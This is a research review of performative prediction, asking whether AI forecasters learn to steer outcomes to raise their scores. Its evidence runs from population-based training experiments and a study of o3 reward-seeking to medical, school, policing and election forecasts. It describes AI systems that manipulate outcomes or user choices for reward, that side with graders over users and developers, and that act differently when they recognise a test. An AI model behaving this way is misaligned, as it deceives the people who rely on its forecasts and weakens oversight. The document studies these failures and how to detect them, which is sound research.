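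Where several forecasts remain, people may agree on which outcome is best. Almost everyone with money in a sound bank would prefer the 10% forecast to the 90% one, so a written rule for choosing it would be easy to defend. But if forecasts of 30% and 70% for the same election candidate would each come true, no rule for choosing between them could satisfy both parties. Publishing a range from 30% to 70%, or nothing at all, would be fairer. A narrower range, from the baseline to one of the two forecasts, could still help one side.

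Whether ranges work in practice depends on how people use them. Heitzig assumes that the founder reacts to the midpoint, but depositors might fix on the worst number. If the newspaper printed "10% to 90%" and they all acted on 90%, the chance of a run would be 90%. The range would be correct, but the bank would probably fail. Researchers could test how people respond by giving some groups a single number and others a range, then letting them decide whether to withdraw money from a simulated bank.

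## Whether trained predictors learn to steer

The theorems about scoring rules describe an adviser that maximises its expected score, including any gain from changing the outcome. An AI system trained to forecast may not do this. Training compares forecasts and favours the better ones, so it favours steering only if the comparison includes the forecasts' effects on the outcome.

### The sceptical case

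Suppose a developer trains a model on inflation figures from 1950 to 2020. The model forecasts inflation for 1980, and the developer adjusts the model to bring its forecast closer to the recorded figure. The forecast can't change what inflation was in 1980, so this training doesn't reward a tendency to steer outcomes.

In their 2025 account of the Scientist AI design, Bengio and colleagues argue that an agent trained to maximise reward alters the real world to get more of it, whereas training their predictor changes only its parameters to fit a static set of data, with no feedback from the world. The predictor also starts afresh with every question, so it can't carry a plan from one forecast to the next.

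They also think hidden goals are unlikely to arise by accident. A theory of the world that included such a goal would need a longer description, and in their design each extra bit halves a theory's prior probability. Ten extra bits reduce it by a factor of 1,024, and an elaborate scheme would need many more than ten. Planning would also use computing capacity that the network needs for accurate prediction.

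Bengio and colleagues concede that a system maximising its long-term accuracy might try to make the world more predictable. They also concede that even a pure predictor could face several self-fulfilling forecasts and in effect be free to pick one.

The argument is convincing about what this kind of training rewards, but less so about what it produces. On a fixed record, a strictly proper scoring rule gives the honest report the highest expected score, so a system that reports its true estimate and a system that reports whatever will score best give identical answers and get the same training scores. They differ only when a forecast can move the outcome, which never happens in the record. A general aim of scoring well might not need a long description, and a system with that aim would be just as accurate on past data.

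### Four routes to steering

Hudson takes up the sceptics' question in *Joint Scoring Rules* and lists four ways in which steering could arise even if nobody intends to reward it:

- A model may search through possible forecasts and choose the one with the highest expected score.
- Developers or markets may select the models that score best.
- A model trained only on history may generalise badly once it knows that its forecasts have effects.
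- Developers may build powerful models by some method other than gradient descent, the standard procedure of many small adjustments that each reduce the error.

Hudson cites earlier theoretical work on internal search but offers no experiment on it. In the inflation example, a harmless search and a harmful one would use the same knowledge of how people react and differ only in what they look for. A search for the announcement that matches its own result finds 40%, while a search for the one with the highest expected quadratic score finds 0%. The Scientist AI design keeps the matching search in separate code, but a language model that reasons at length before answering could do either search as it reasons.

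### Selecting the models that score best

The evidence for selection is better. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built a forecasting task so simple that a learner could hardly miss a chance to steer. At each step the learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, and its penalty is the squared error. The honest forecast is zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be zero at the next step, and so perfectly predictable.

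A forecast just above 0.5 adds 0.25 to the expected penalty for the second number. If the first number otherwise has a variance of 1, steering also removes a penalty of 1 at the next step, so the expected total falls from 2 to 1.25. Ordinary training compares each forecast only with the numbers that have just appeared, so it doesn't count this later reduction, and learners trained that way passed the test.

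Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth, then randomly adjusts every learner's settings, such as how fast it learns. It ranks learners by their error on the last step of the interval, and that error is lower for a learner that forecast more than 0.5 one step earlier. With large populations the learners often failed the test, although the task and the penalty were the same as before. Larger populations failed more often because they are more likely to contain an outlier that steers. Shorter intervals also increased failures because poor performers are replaced more often.

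The same paper has a result that involves no selection. In another task, a learner repeatedly decides whether to cooperate with its own future self. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. The designers want a learner that considers only the current round, and such a learner would refuse. But Q-learning, a standard method that estimates what each action earns from experience, kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three runs out of five. It overestimated cooperation because it tended to repeat its last action, so it mostly saw cooperation follow cooperation, which scores 0, and refusal follow refusal, which scores −0.5.

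A forecaster could make the same mistake. If a newspaper's AI had published a 90% chance of a bank run for months, runs would keep happening and its forecasts would keep scoring well. The AI might attribute those scores to accurate forecasting, even though its earlier forecasts had caused the runs.

No experiment here directly tests Hudson's worry about methods other than gradient descent. Population-based training comes close, because it copies the best performers instead of following a gradient. But Krueger and colleagues saw the same failure when they replaced this selection with REINFORCE, a gradient method, and had it maximise reward over more than one round. So the kind of algorithm seems to matter less than whether it compares results that the system's own behaviour helped to produce.

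A remedy called context swapping moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so another learner gets the benefit of its steering. In both tasks, this reduced steering nearly to its ordinary level, although some small populations with short intervals still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The remedy did not work well in a more realistic simulation of a news service that predicts which article a reader will click and puts that article at the top. Seeing an article makes the reader more interested in its topic, and readers who are shown things they dislike use the service less. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without. Population-based training made the service accurate sooner, but readers' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of readers changed faster. This extra change appeared only in systems that were more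 than 60% accurate, and less accurate systems changed their readers less than they did under ordinary training. Tests on weak predictors may therefore miss a problem that appears in stronger ones.

Every recommendation in this simulation affects the reader, whichever method trained the service, so some change was certain. The simulation is also only loosely related to public forecasts, since no reader sees a probability and acts on it. The task with two random numbers is more relevant, because the forecast itself changes what happens next.

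### When training includes the effects of forecasts

A developer can reward steering without choosing between models. In the drift example with a baseline of 70%, repeated retraining moved the forecast from 80% back towards 70%, because retraining treats recorded outcomes as unaffected by the forecast. Reinforcement learning tries different outputs and makes the better-rewarded ones more common. It would favour 80% on the same records, because that forecast scores 0.005 more on average.

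This signal can be very weak. The score for a single event depends heavily on luck, so a developer would need about 17,000 forecasts at each level for a gap of 0.005 to reach twice its standard error. In the inflation example, where announcing 0% scores 0.04 more than announcing the self-consistent 40%, about 420 forecasts at each level would be enough. A system that made one national forecast a year would not learn to steer from this signal, but a navigation service with millions of users could.

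Hudson tested what happens when the signal is strong. In a toy environment, a simulated user chooses among eight actions, each of which can lead to any of eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network sets the true probabilities based on the action and eight background variables. The user has random preferences and is more likely to choose an action the better its forecast looks. A second network learns to forecast the outcome of every action. Hudson deliberately passed the training signal through the user's choice, so training rewarded any gain in the network's score that came from changing what the user did.

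The effect is easiest to see in symbols. If D is the probability that the user takes an action and s is the expected score of the forecast for it, the network maximises the sum of D × s over all eight actions. A small change in the forecasts changes that total by

sum of D × (change in s) + sum of s × (change in D).

The left-hand sum rewards accuracy, while the right-hand sum rewards moving the user towards actions that score well. Training on past records omits the right-hand sum.

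With both sums included, the network became more accurate about whichever action the user took than under any other training method, because it steered the user towards predictable actions. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the user's benefit stopped growing at about the same time. The problem also reinforced itself, because once a false forecast had put the user off an action, D was small for that action and the network gained little by correcting the forecast.

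Zero-sum training, in which the network earns its own score minus a rival's, prevented this. For the rival, Hudson tried both an exact copy of the network and a slightly different version made by randomly switching off parts of it. In both cases, accuracy rose across all actions, and the user's benefit kept growing past the level where it had stalled under ordinary training.

Hudson then took a network that had already learned to steer and tried to train it to stop. Taking the user's choice out of the training signal reduced steering, and zero-sum training against an exact copy did about as well. The formula implies this result, because a change of action raises both scores equally and the right-hand sum cancels. Training against the slightly different version reduced steering faster and by more. Hudson speculates that this is because the user tried a wider range of actions.

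In a robustness check that bears directly on the sceptical case, Hudson first trained the network on historical data, and this made no major difference to the results. In this small setting, then, the initial training did little to prevent steering once later training rewarded influence. The experiment can't show whether a network would begin to steer without that reward, because Hudson supplied it on purpose.

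### Do models pursue the score itself?

A model that is trained only on past events and never rewarded for its influence could still steer outcomes once people act on its forecasts. To do so, it would have to aim for a high score and not only for accuracy. Researchers call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what its grader, the process that scores its outputs, will reward.

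Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. A model that aims to please its grader behaves the same as one that aims to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers therefore changed what the models believed about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents implying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on documents implying the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking an explicit promise.

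| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models also increasingly sided with the grader over users and developers during training, while their choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. The researchers then tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. Beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 33 points on average, and by 86 points in a version that had learned to cheat on tests for reward.

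This is the best evidence that reinforcement learning can produce the kind of motive the theorems assume, but it doesn't show that a forecaster would steer. The tasks involved coding and promises, and Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task, so a model might seek reward when it writes code but not when it forecasts. To steer, a reward-seeking forecaster would also have to notice that its announcement could affect the event and expect to be graded on what happened afterwards.

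The finding also doesn't hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3 but did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. It differs from o3 in many ways, so we can't tell from this result which feature of o3's training mattered.

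Varied training is one possible reason a predictor might learn to steer. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to study when training should favour reasoning about reward over habits that earn reward without it. In this model, even very rare reasoning about reward comes to dominate if the training is varied enough, though the rarer it is at first, the more variety it needs. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and reports checks of the framework on several models and training set-ups. Researchers could use such measurements to test whether variety has the predicted effect.

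That argument is weaker for a system that only forecasts. In coding, a habit that suits one kind of task may fail on another, while working out what the grader wants helps on all of them. In forecasting, a proper scoring rule rewards honest estimation on every question that the forecast can't affect, so training on varied questions gives score-seeking no obvious advantage over honesty. The danger is greater for a general-purpose model that learned to please flawed graders on other tasks before it started forecasting.

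### Training on questions with known answers

A developer can train a language model to forecast real events using questions that have already been resolved. The developer picks events that happened after the model's training data ends, such as whether a parliament passed a bill, asks for a probability, and rewards the model according to a proper scoring rule. This is reinforcement learning, but the sceptical argument still applies because the bill passed or failed before the model answered, so the model can't improve its score by changing the result.

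The protection lasts only as long as the outcomes are settled before the model predicts them. A developer who runs out of resolved questions may use open ones, publish the forecasts and reward the model when the answers arrive. The forecasts' influence on the outcomes then affects the reward, as in the drift example, even though the scoring rule and the code may be the same. A developer who keeps whichever version scores best on published forecasts creates the kind of selection that Krueger and colleagues studied. Consequence-invariant training would rule out both rewarding the model and selecting versions on the basis of published forecasts that can affect their outcomes.

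A model trained on resolved questions can also learn how forecasts affect events. Those questions include cases where polls changed elections and central-bank projections changed prices, and the model has to learn such patterns to predict well. This gives it the knowledge it would need to steer outcomes, but doesn't give it a reason to do so.

None of the experiments above used a model trained only on resolved forecasting questions. For such models, the o3 results show at most that reinforcement learning can lead a model to seek reward. Even if the sceptical argument is correct, it shows only that this training would not reward steering.

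### Matched questions as a test

Researchers could settle much of this by comparing a model's forecasts on pairs of questions that differ only in whether the model can influence the outcome. In an experimental market or a simulated town, they could measure how people respond to randomly chosen forecasts, then tell the model which of its own forecasts people will read and which will stay sealed until the outcome is known.

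A gap between sealed and published forecasts is evidence of steering only under some reaction functions. In the inflation example, an honest adviser could announce 20% when the forecast stays sealed and 40% when people will read it, because each is correct in its own setting. The drift example is more useful because the baseline and the self-consistent forecast are both 70%. An adviser that is honest by either standard announces 70% whether or not people will read the forecast, while one that maximises its quadratic score announces 80% when they will.

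An announcement of 80% might still come from a mistaken estimate of how people react. The researchers could check this by separately asking the model how likely the event would be if it announced 80%. If the model answers 72.5% but still announces 80%, its forecast contradicts its own estimate.

Changing the reward would give stronger evidence of whether an adviser steers. A bonus that depends only on the outcome leaves the scoring rule strictly proper, so it should never affect a sealed forecast or an honest published one, but it does affect the forecasts of an adviser that steers.

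| Payment | Sealed forecast | Published, honest | Published, score-maximising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic score | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| Quadratic score, plus 1 if the event happens | 70% | 70% | 100% |
| Quadratic score, plus 1 if it does not | 70% | 70% | 55% |

If a model's published forecasts changed with the bonus but its sealed forecasts did not, the model would be steering. Ordinary error would be very unlikely to produce that pattern.

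The test needs far fewer cases than the training signal does, because researchers can compare the forecasts directly instead of averaging out chance variation in the outcomes. If the difference within a pair typically varies by 20 points for unrelated reasons, about 30 pairs would usually reveal an average shift of 10 points, and about 3,000 pairs would reveal a shift of 1 point.

But a capable model may recognise the test. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Højmark and colleagues also saw one model reason that it should side with users because graders would reward that. A reward-seeking model could therefore forecast honestly in the test only because it expects graders to reward honesty. Researchers could reduce this risk by describing the reward in training documents, as Højmark and colleagues did, instead of in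 the question. They could also run the comparison inside a working service that seals a random share of its forecasts.

The most informative version would compare models with different training histories. Sceptics should expect no gap in a model trained only on settled outcomes, so finding one would refute the strong form of their case. If gaps appeared only in models that had learned from their own published forecasts, or that developers had selected for their scores on those forecasts, developers could prevent much of the problem by keeping the results of published forecasts out of training.

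## How far forecasts move outcomes in practice

An adviser can gain by steering an outcome only if its forecasts affect that outcome, so the size of the incentive has to be measured in each setting. Suppose an adviser's influence is how far the event's probability moves for each point added to the forecast. Under the quadratic scoring rule, the forecast with the highest expected score differs from the resulting probability by at most half that influence. If the probability moves by only a fiftieth of a point, the error is at most one percentage point.

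For a forecast to change an outcome, people usually have to believe it, act on that belief, and change the event by acting. For small changes, the forecast's influence is the product of the effects at these three steps. Suppose that raising a forecast by 10 points raises readers' own estimates by 5 points, that each of those points leads another 1% of readers to act, and that each extra 1% who act adds 0.2 points to the event's probability. The 10-point increase in the forecast then raises the event's probability by 1 point, an influence of 0.1. A weak effect at any one step is enough to make the influence small, and few studies measure all three.

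### Life support after cardiac arrest

Many cardiac arrest patients remain in a coma after doctors restart their hearts. Doctors then forecast whether the brain will recover. If the forecast is poor, they and the family may decide to withdraw life support.

Withdrawing treatment after a cardiac arrest is almost certain to lead to death. *Implementation of locally processed neuron-specific enolase is associated with improved guideline-concordant neuroprognostication* covers 321 people admitted to intensive care between January 2022 and March 2026 after a cardiac arrest outside hospital. Doctors withdrew treatment from 69 of them because of a poor neurological forecast, and 68 of the 69 died in hospital.

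The link from belief to action is also strong. In the hospital records behind *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients*, doctors stopped life-sustaining treatment for most or nearly all patients whose prognosis was poor or very likely poor, and for about a third of those whose prognosis was unclear. Patients with a poor prognosis are the most badly injured, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the forecast. But the German guidelines these doctors followed recommend withdrawing treatment when the prognosis is poor, so the forecast itself is a reason to stop treatment.

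It is harder to say how much a formal forecast adds to what doctors already believe. Lagebrant's *Feasibility study of predicting functional outcome after cardiac arrest* looked back at 1,829 patients from a large trial of cooling treatment. Doctors withdrew life support from the same share of patients, 36%, with or without a formal assessment under the trial's rules, but they did so at a median of 141 hours after the arrest with an assessment and 53 hours without one. Formal forecasting might therefore delay withdrawal without making it less common. But the assessments were not randomly assigned, and they took place at a median of 110 hours, so patients who had already died or woken up could not receive one.

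The largest gap in the evidence is how patients who died after treatment was withdrawn would have fared if it had continued. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes Hans, a 62-year-old whose doctors and family withdraw treatment after a poor prognosis. If the prognosis was wrong, nobody will find out. Likewise, if an AI adviser lies about a plan and the user never tries it, nobody will discover the lie.

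Elmer and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, studied 2,391 comatose patients at one centre. Of these, 1,431 died from organ failure or after doctors withdrew life support, so their potential to recover was unknown. Thirty-eight experts reviewed these cases and estimated each patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if life-sustaining treatment had continued.

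| Chance of recovery | Cases where at least one expert saw this chance | Cases where every expert did |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 63.8% | 15.9% |
| 5% or more | 31.0% | 4.9% |
| 10% or more | 14.2% | 1.3% |

The middle column makes the problem look larger than the experts as a group thought it was. Each case had about three reviewers and counted if just one of them was optimistic, but the median estimate was below 1%. The experts may also have been too pessimistic, because they knew that the patients had died and had trained in hospitals where withdrawal hides mistaken forecasts. The records alone can't show how many of the 1,431 could have recovered, so the share of all the patients with the potential for a good outcome could be anywhere from 26%, if none of them could have, to 86%, if all of them could have.

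Better evidence comes from patients whose treatment continued. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed 101 people in eight German hospitals who were still comatose after three days and whose doctors did not withdraw treatment in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had recovered well. The researchers checked whether the standard warning signs, such as absent eye reflexes or severely abnormal brain waves, had identified those who did not.

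Two or more bad signs together were reliable. None of the 16 patients who had them at the last check within two weeks recovered well. With so few patients, that result is compatible with a true recovery rate as high as 20%, but Goetze and colleagues point to larger Korean and Italian studies, where withdrawal was rare or absent, that also found no false alarms. Single early signs were less reliable. Among patients who went on to recover well, 5 of 29 had absent eye reflexes in the first week.

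Goetze and colleagues also looked at 39 patients whom they had excluded because doctors withdrew treatment early. These patients' test results were at least as bad as those of patients who fared poorly despite continued care. This suggests that most of the 39 were unlikely to recover even with continued treatment, although clinicians knew the test results and could still have limited treatment after the first month.

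Whether a forecast changes a patient's chance of recovery depends on when doctors act on it and how much evidence they have. Withdrawing life support mostly changes when the patient dies if several signs point to a poor outcome after two weeks, but it can remove a real chance of recovery if doctors act on a single sign in the first few days.

In that second situation, paying an adviser for accuracy would be dangerous. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of recovery with continued treatment, and doctors withdraw treatment if the forecast is below 1%. Forecasts of 0% and 20% are then both self-consistent, meaning each is correct once doctors act on it. But the 0% forecast, which leads doctors to withdraw treatment, has the higher expected quadratic score, at 0 compared with −0.16. The difference is 32 times the gain from exaggerating in the earlier drift example, where the adviser's influence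 was 0.25.

An AI system could also repeat doctors' mistakes without seeking a higher score. De-Arteaga and Elmer (2022), in *Self-fulfilling prophecies and machine learning in resuscitation science*, describe four ways this can happen:

- A model trained on past records learns doctors' pessimism as if it were a fact about the patients, because the records don't fully account for treatment decisions.
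- Doctors and the model reinforce each other's beliefs.
- The model makes a new mistake, which doctors' decisions then turn into a correct forecast.
- A forecast that used to be right stays in use after medicine improves, and keeps patients from the treatment that would now save them.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* reviews earlier research and doesn't estimate how often forecasts change outcomes. It suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. That would reduce the effect of past decisions on new forecasts, but it would also leave less data about the sickest patients.

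### Forecasts of death in cancer clinics

Doctors don't always act on a forecast so readily. Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised trial with 20,506 cancer patients, reported in *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*. An algorithm identified patients with at least a 10% risk of dying within six months. Their oncologists received lists of these patients and a text message on the morning of each appointment, prompting them to discuss the patient's wishes. Clinics started using the system at different, randomly chosen times, so the researchers could compare results with and without it.

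| Outcome | Without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments with high-risk patients that included the conversation | 3.4% | 13.5% |
| Appointments with other patients that included the conversation | 0.9% | 3.0% |
| Chemotherapy or similar treatment in the last two weeks of life | 10.4% | 7.5% |
| Intensive care in the last month of life | 16.9% | 15.7% |
| Death in hospital | 11.7% | 11.9% |

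Conversations with high-risk patients became about four times as common, but more than 86% of appointments with them still included no such conversation. The drop in chemotherapy near the end of life was statistically significant after adjustment. Intensive care use, hospice use and deaths in hospital did not change detectably.

The trial can't show how much of this was due to the forecasts. Oncologists also received weekly emails comparing them with their colleagues, and conversations roughly tripled even among patients the algorithm had not flagged. The researchers recorded deaths but did not report whether the system affected survival, which is what the algorithm forecast. The trial therefore shows that forecasts combined with reminders can change what doctors do, but not that they change whether the forecasts come true.

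### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin gave schools a forecast of each pupil's chance of finishing high school on time and labeled the pupil low, moderate or high risk. Officials wanted the high-risk forecasts to prove wrong, because the label was meant to bring extra help.

*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) estimates how labels affect graduation rates by comparing pupils just above and just below the cut-offs between labels. These pupils have almost the same score and differ in little except their label, so graduation rates should jump at the cut-off if the label matters.

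| Change of label | Estimated effect on graduation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 points |
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 points |

Both estimates are in the hoped-for direction, but both are also compatible with no effect. An increase of 4.8 points would be valuable, since it is roughly the gap between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The method measures the system's effect only on pupils near the cut-offs, not on those at much higher risk.

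Perdomo and colleagues also summarise two randomised trials of similar warning systems elsewhere. In the first, with 73 schools and about 38,000 pupils, chronic absence fell slightly after a year, but suspensions and low grades did not change. The second covered 41 schools over two years, and its conclusions were similar.

The process probably broke down between schools believing the forecasts and acting on them. About two-thirds of schools regularly logged on to see the forecasts, and the forecasts ranked pupils well. Of the pupils labelled low risk, 97% graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70% of those labelled high risk. But *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state did not prescribe what schools should do about a high score or systematically record what they did, so nobody knows whether the help was ineffective or pupils never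 received it.

The label may also have affected the pupils. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) quotes a young woman who thought her schools had probably considered her high risk. She said such lists don't give children a chance because "you're already labeling them." A label that discourages pupils or lowers teachers' expectations could cancel some of the benefit of extra help. The estimates in the table measure only the net effect.

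The Wisconsin data also show why a wrong forecast is poor evidence that the forecast changed the outcome. Among white pupils given about a 35% chance of graduating, about 80% graduated. That gap of 45 points is about nine times the estimated effect of the high-risk label. Unless the label works far better for these pupils than for those near the cut-off, most of the gap is ordinary forecasting error rather than an effect of the warnings.

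The state retrained its models every year on pupils whose results were already known, so training did not reward the system for steering outcomes. But retraining can still undo a forecast's benefit. Suppose the estimate of 4.8 points is right, and a pupil with a 75% chance of graduating gets the high-risk label. Help raises that chance to about 80%. A model retrained on such pupils would forecast 80% for the next similar pupil, who would get only a moderate-risk label and, without the extra help, have a 75% chance again.

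### Predicted crime and police patrols

Crime forecasts can change what the police record without changing how much crime there is. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime. Residents report 20 offences a month in each, and a patrol finds another 20 wherever it goes. If software sends the patrol to the district with more recorded crime, the first district it visits will have 40 recorded offences and the other 20. The patrol will then return to the same district every month, and the forecast of more recorded crime there will always be right.

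Simulations suggest this loop could be powerful. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) analysed a model in which police learn only about the crimes they discover themselves. In the model, an area with even slightly more crime than another eventually receives all the patrols. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) applied a published policing algorithm to drug arrests in Oakland, California. The algorithm would have sent officers mainly to Black and poorer neighbourhoods, although survey-based estimates suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly across the city. Oakland's police had not used the algorithm, so this result comes from a simulation based on real records.

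Field trials have found smaller effects, and in the opposite direction. In *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, Mohler and colleagues (2015) randomly chose each day whether Los Angeles officers would patrol areas selected by an algorithm or by human analysts. They estimated that an average amount of patrolling reduced crime by 7.4% when guided by the algorithm and had no significant effect when guided by analysts. The algorithm's forecasts were therefore mildly self-defeating, since acting on them prevented some of the predicted crime. Some of the researchers had co-founded the company that sold the software, which is a reason to want independent trials.

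A follow-up by Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between days when police used the algorithm's forecasts and days when they used the analysts'. This doesn't rule out a feedback loop, because the analysts also worked from past crime records, so both methods could share the same bias.

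### Election forecasts and turnout

Elections are a common example of performative prediction, but most of the evidence comes from experiments outside real elections. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2021) compared forecasts of a candidate's chance of winning with the more familiar forecasts of vote share. The probabilities made people more certain of the result, confused many of them and reduced turnout in the experiments.

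If a forecaster expects a candidate to get 52% of the vote in a two-way race, with a typical error of 2 points, the candidate has about an 84% chance of winning. Both numbers describe the same narrow lead, but a reader who treats the 84% like a vote share will expect a landslide.

This is good evidence that forecasts change beliefs, but the evidence that those beliefs change behaviour is weaker. Pew Research Center's *Use of election forecasts in campaign coverage can confuse voters* (2018) reports that very high or very low probabilities reduced voting in a behavioural economics game. Such a game leaves out party loyalty, habit, campaigning and the other contests on the ballot, which bring people to the polls whatever the forecast.

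Survey data on the 2016 US presidential election are also consistent with forecasts lowering turnout. In an earlier version of the paper, Westwood and colleagues report that Democrats and independents were unusually confident of a decisive result, and that people who were this confident were less likely to say they had voted. But confidence and voting may share other causes, such as how closely a person follows politics. The researchers wrote in *Response to FiveThirtyEight's Podcast about our paper* that their work can't definitively show whether forecasts played a decisive role in that election.

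Even if a forecast lowered turnout, it would rarely change the winner. If a candidate leads by 52% to 48%, nearly 8% of the candidate's supporters would have to stay home to produce a tie, assuming the other side's turnout held up. With a lead of 50.5% to 49.5%, 2% would be enough. But a well-calibrated forecaster would seldom be confident about a race that close, so the forecasts most likely to keep people at home usually concern races that the leader would win anyway. The risk of changing the winner is greatest when forecasters are confident and wrong.

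A commenter on *About those claims that the election forecasts hurt the Democrats in November* (2021) argues that polls can affect votes in many ways in a primary with several similar candidates, but much less in a general election between two parties. In a primary, supporters of a trailing candidate can switch to a similar one with a better chance. Another commenter pointed out that a machine-learning paper had cited Westwood and colleagues as showing that forecasts affect turnout and hence the final result. Their experiments don't establish that forecasts change the final result.

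Chan's election formula, in which announcing that the favourite is certain to win cuts their chance of winning to 50%, is therefore useful for studying incentives but not for estimating how forecasts affect real voters.

### People with money on the outcome

Betting is the closest human parallel to an adviser rewarded for accurate predictions. A bettor on a prediction market earns money if the event they bet on happens, and some bettors can make it happen.

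The link from action to outcome is strongest when one person controls the event. In October 2025, Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, ended a call with investors by reading out a list of words, including "Bitcoin" and "staking". He explained that he had been following a prediction market on what the company would say. Saying the words settled the bets at once. There is no sign that he had bet on the result, but anyone in his position who had could have been sure of winning.

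In November 2025, US prosecutors charged two Major League Baseball pitchers with arranging the speed or placement of individual pitches so that associates could win bets. Both men pleaded not guilty. The league and the main betting companies responded by limiting bets on single pitches to $200 and excluding them from combined bets, which pay much more. These limits reduce the stake but leave the player's influence unchanged. Similarly, the formula for the error in the best-paid forecast multiplies the adviser's influence by a term that depends on the stake.

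Under US law, prediction markets that operate as regulated exchanges may list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation. An exchange can meet this standard more easily with a contract on the national inflation rate than with one on whether a speaker will say a particular word in a speech.

These cases show that small, easily controlled events are the most exposed to manipulation. They are weaker evidence about forecasts, because neither the executive nor the pitchers needed anyone to believe a prediction, whereas an adviser that can only make announcements can influence events only through what other people believe.

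None of the studies above measured how far an AI system's forecast changes the beliefs of someone who asked for it. People may be quick to believe such a forecast. Someone who asks an AI adviser for the chance of a bank run, for example, may have no estimate of their own and has a reason to trust an adviser with a good record.

### Why influence is not evidence of steering

Forecasts influence outcomes most when a few people decide, a guideline calls for them to act on the forecast, and their action almost settles the outcome. Withdrawing life support on early, thin evidence has all three features. The influence is weak or uncertain when a forecast comes without instructions, as in Wisconsin, or has to change the behavior of millions of voters who have other reasons for what they do. A new AI adviser could therefore have little influence in one job and a great deal in another, even if its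 forecasts were equally good in both.

A forecaster whose predictions strongly influence outcomes could steer them, but the influence alone doesn't show that the forecaster did. A doctor who sincerely expects a patient to die and a doctor who exaggerates the risk to get treatment withdrawn may give the same forecast. The patient dies in both cases, and the hospital's records would look the same. Wisconsin's forecasts may have changed who graduated, even though the software was trained only to match past results.

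An adviser whose forecasts have little influence is not necessarily honest. It might distort its forecasts to try to move an election and fail. To detect manipulation, researchers need to know what the adviser privately expected, or whether its forecasts change when its reward does. The field studies of doctors, schools, patrols and voters measured neither.
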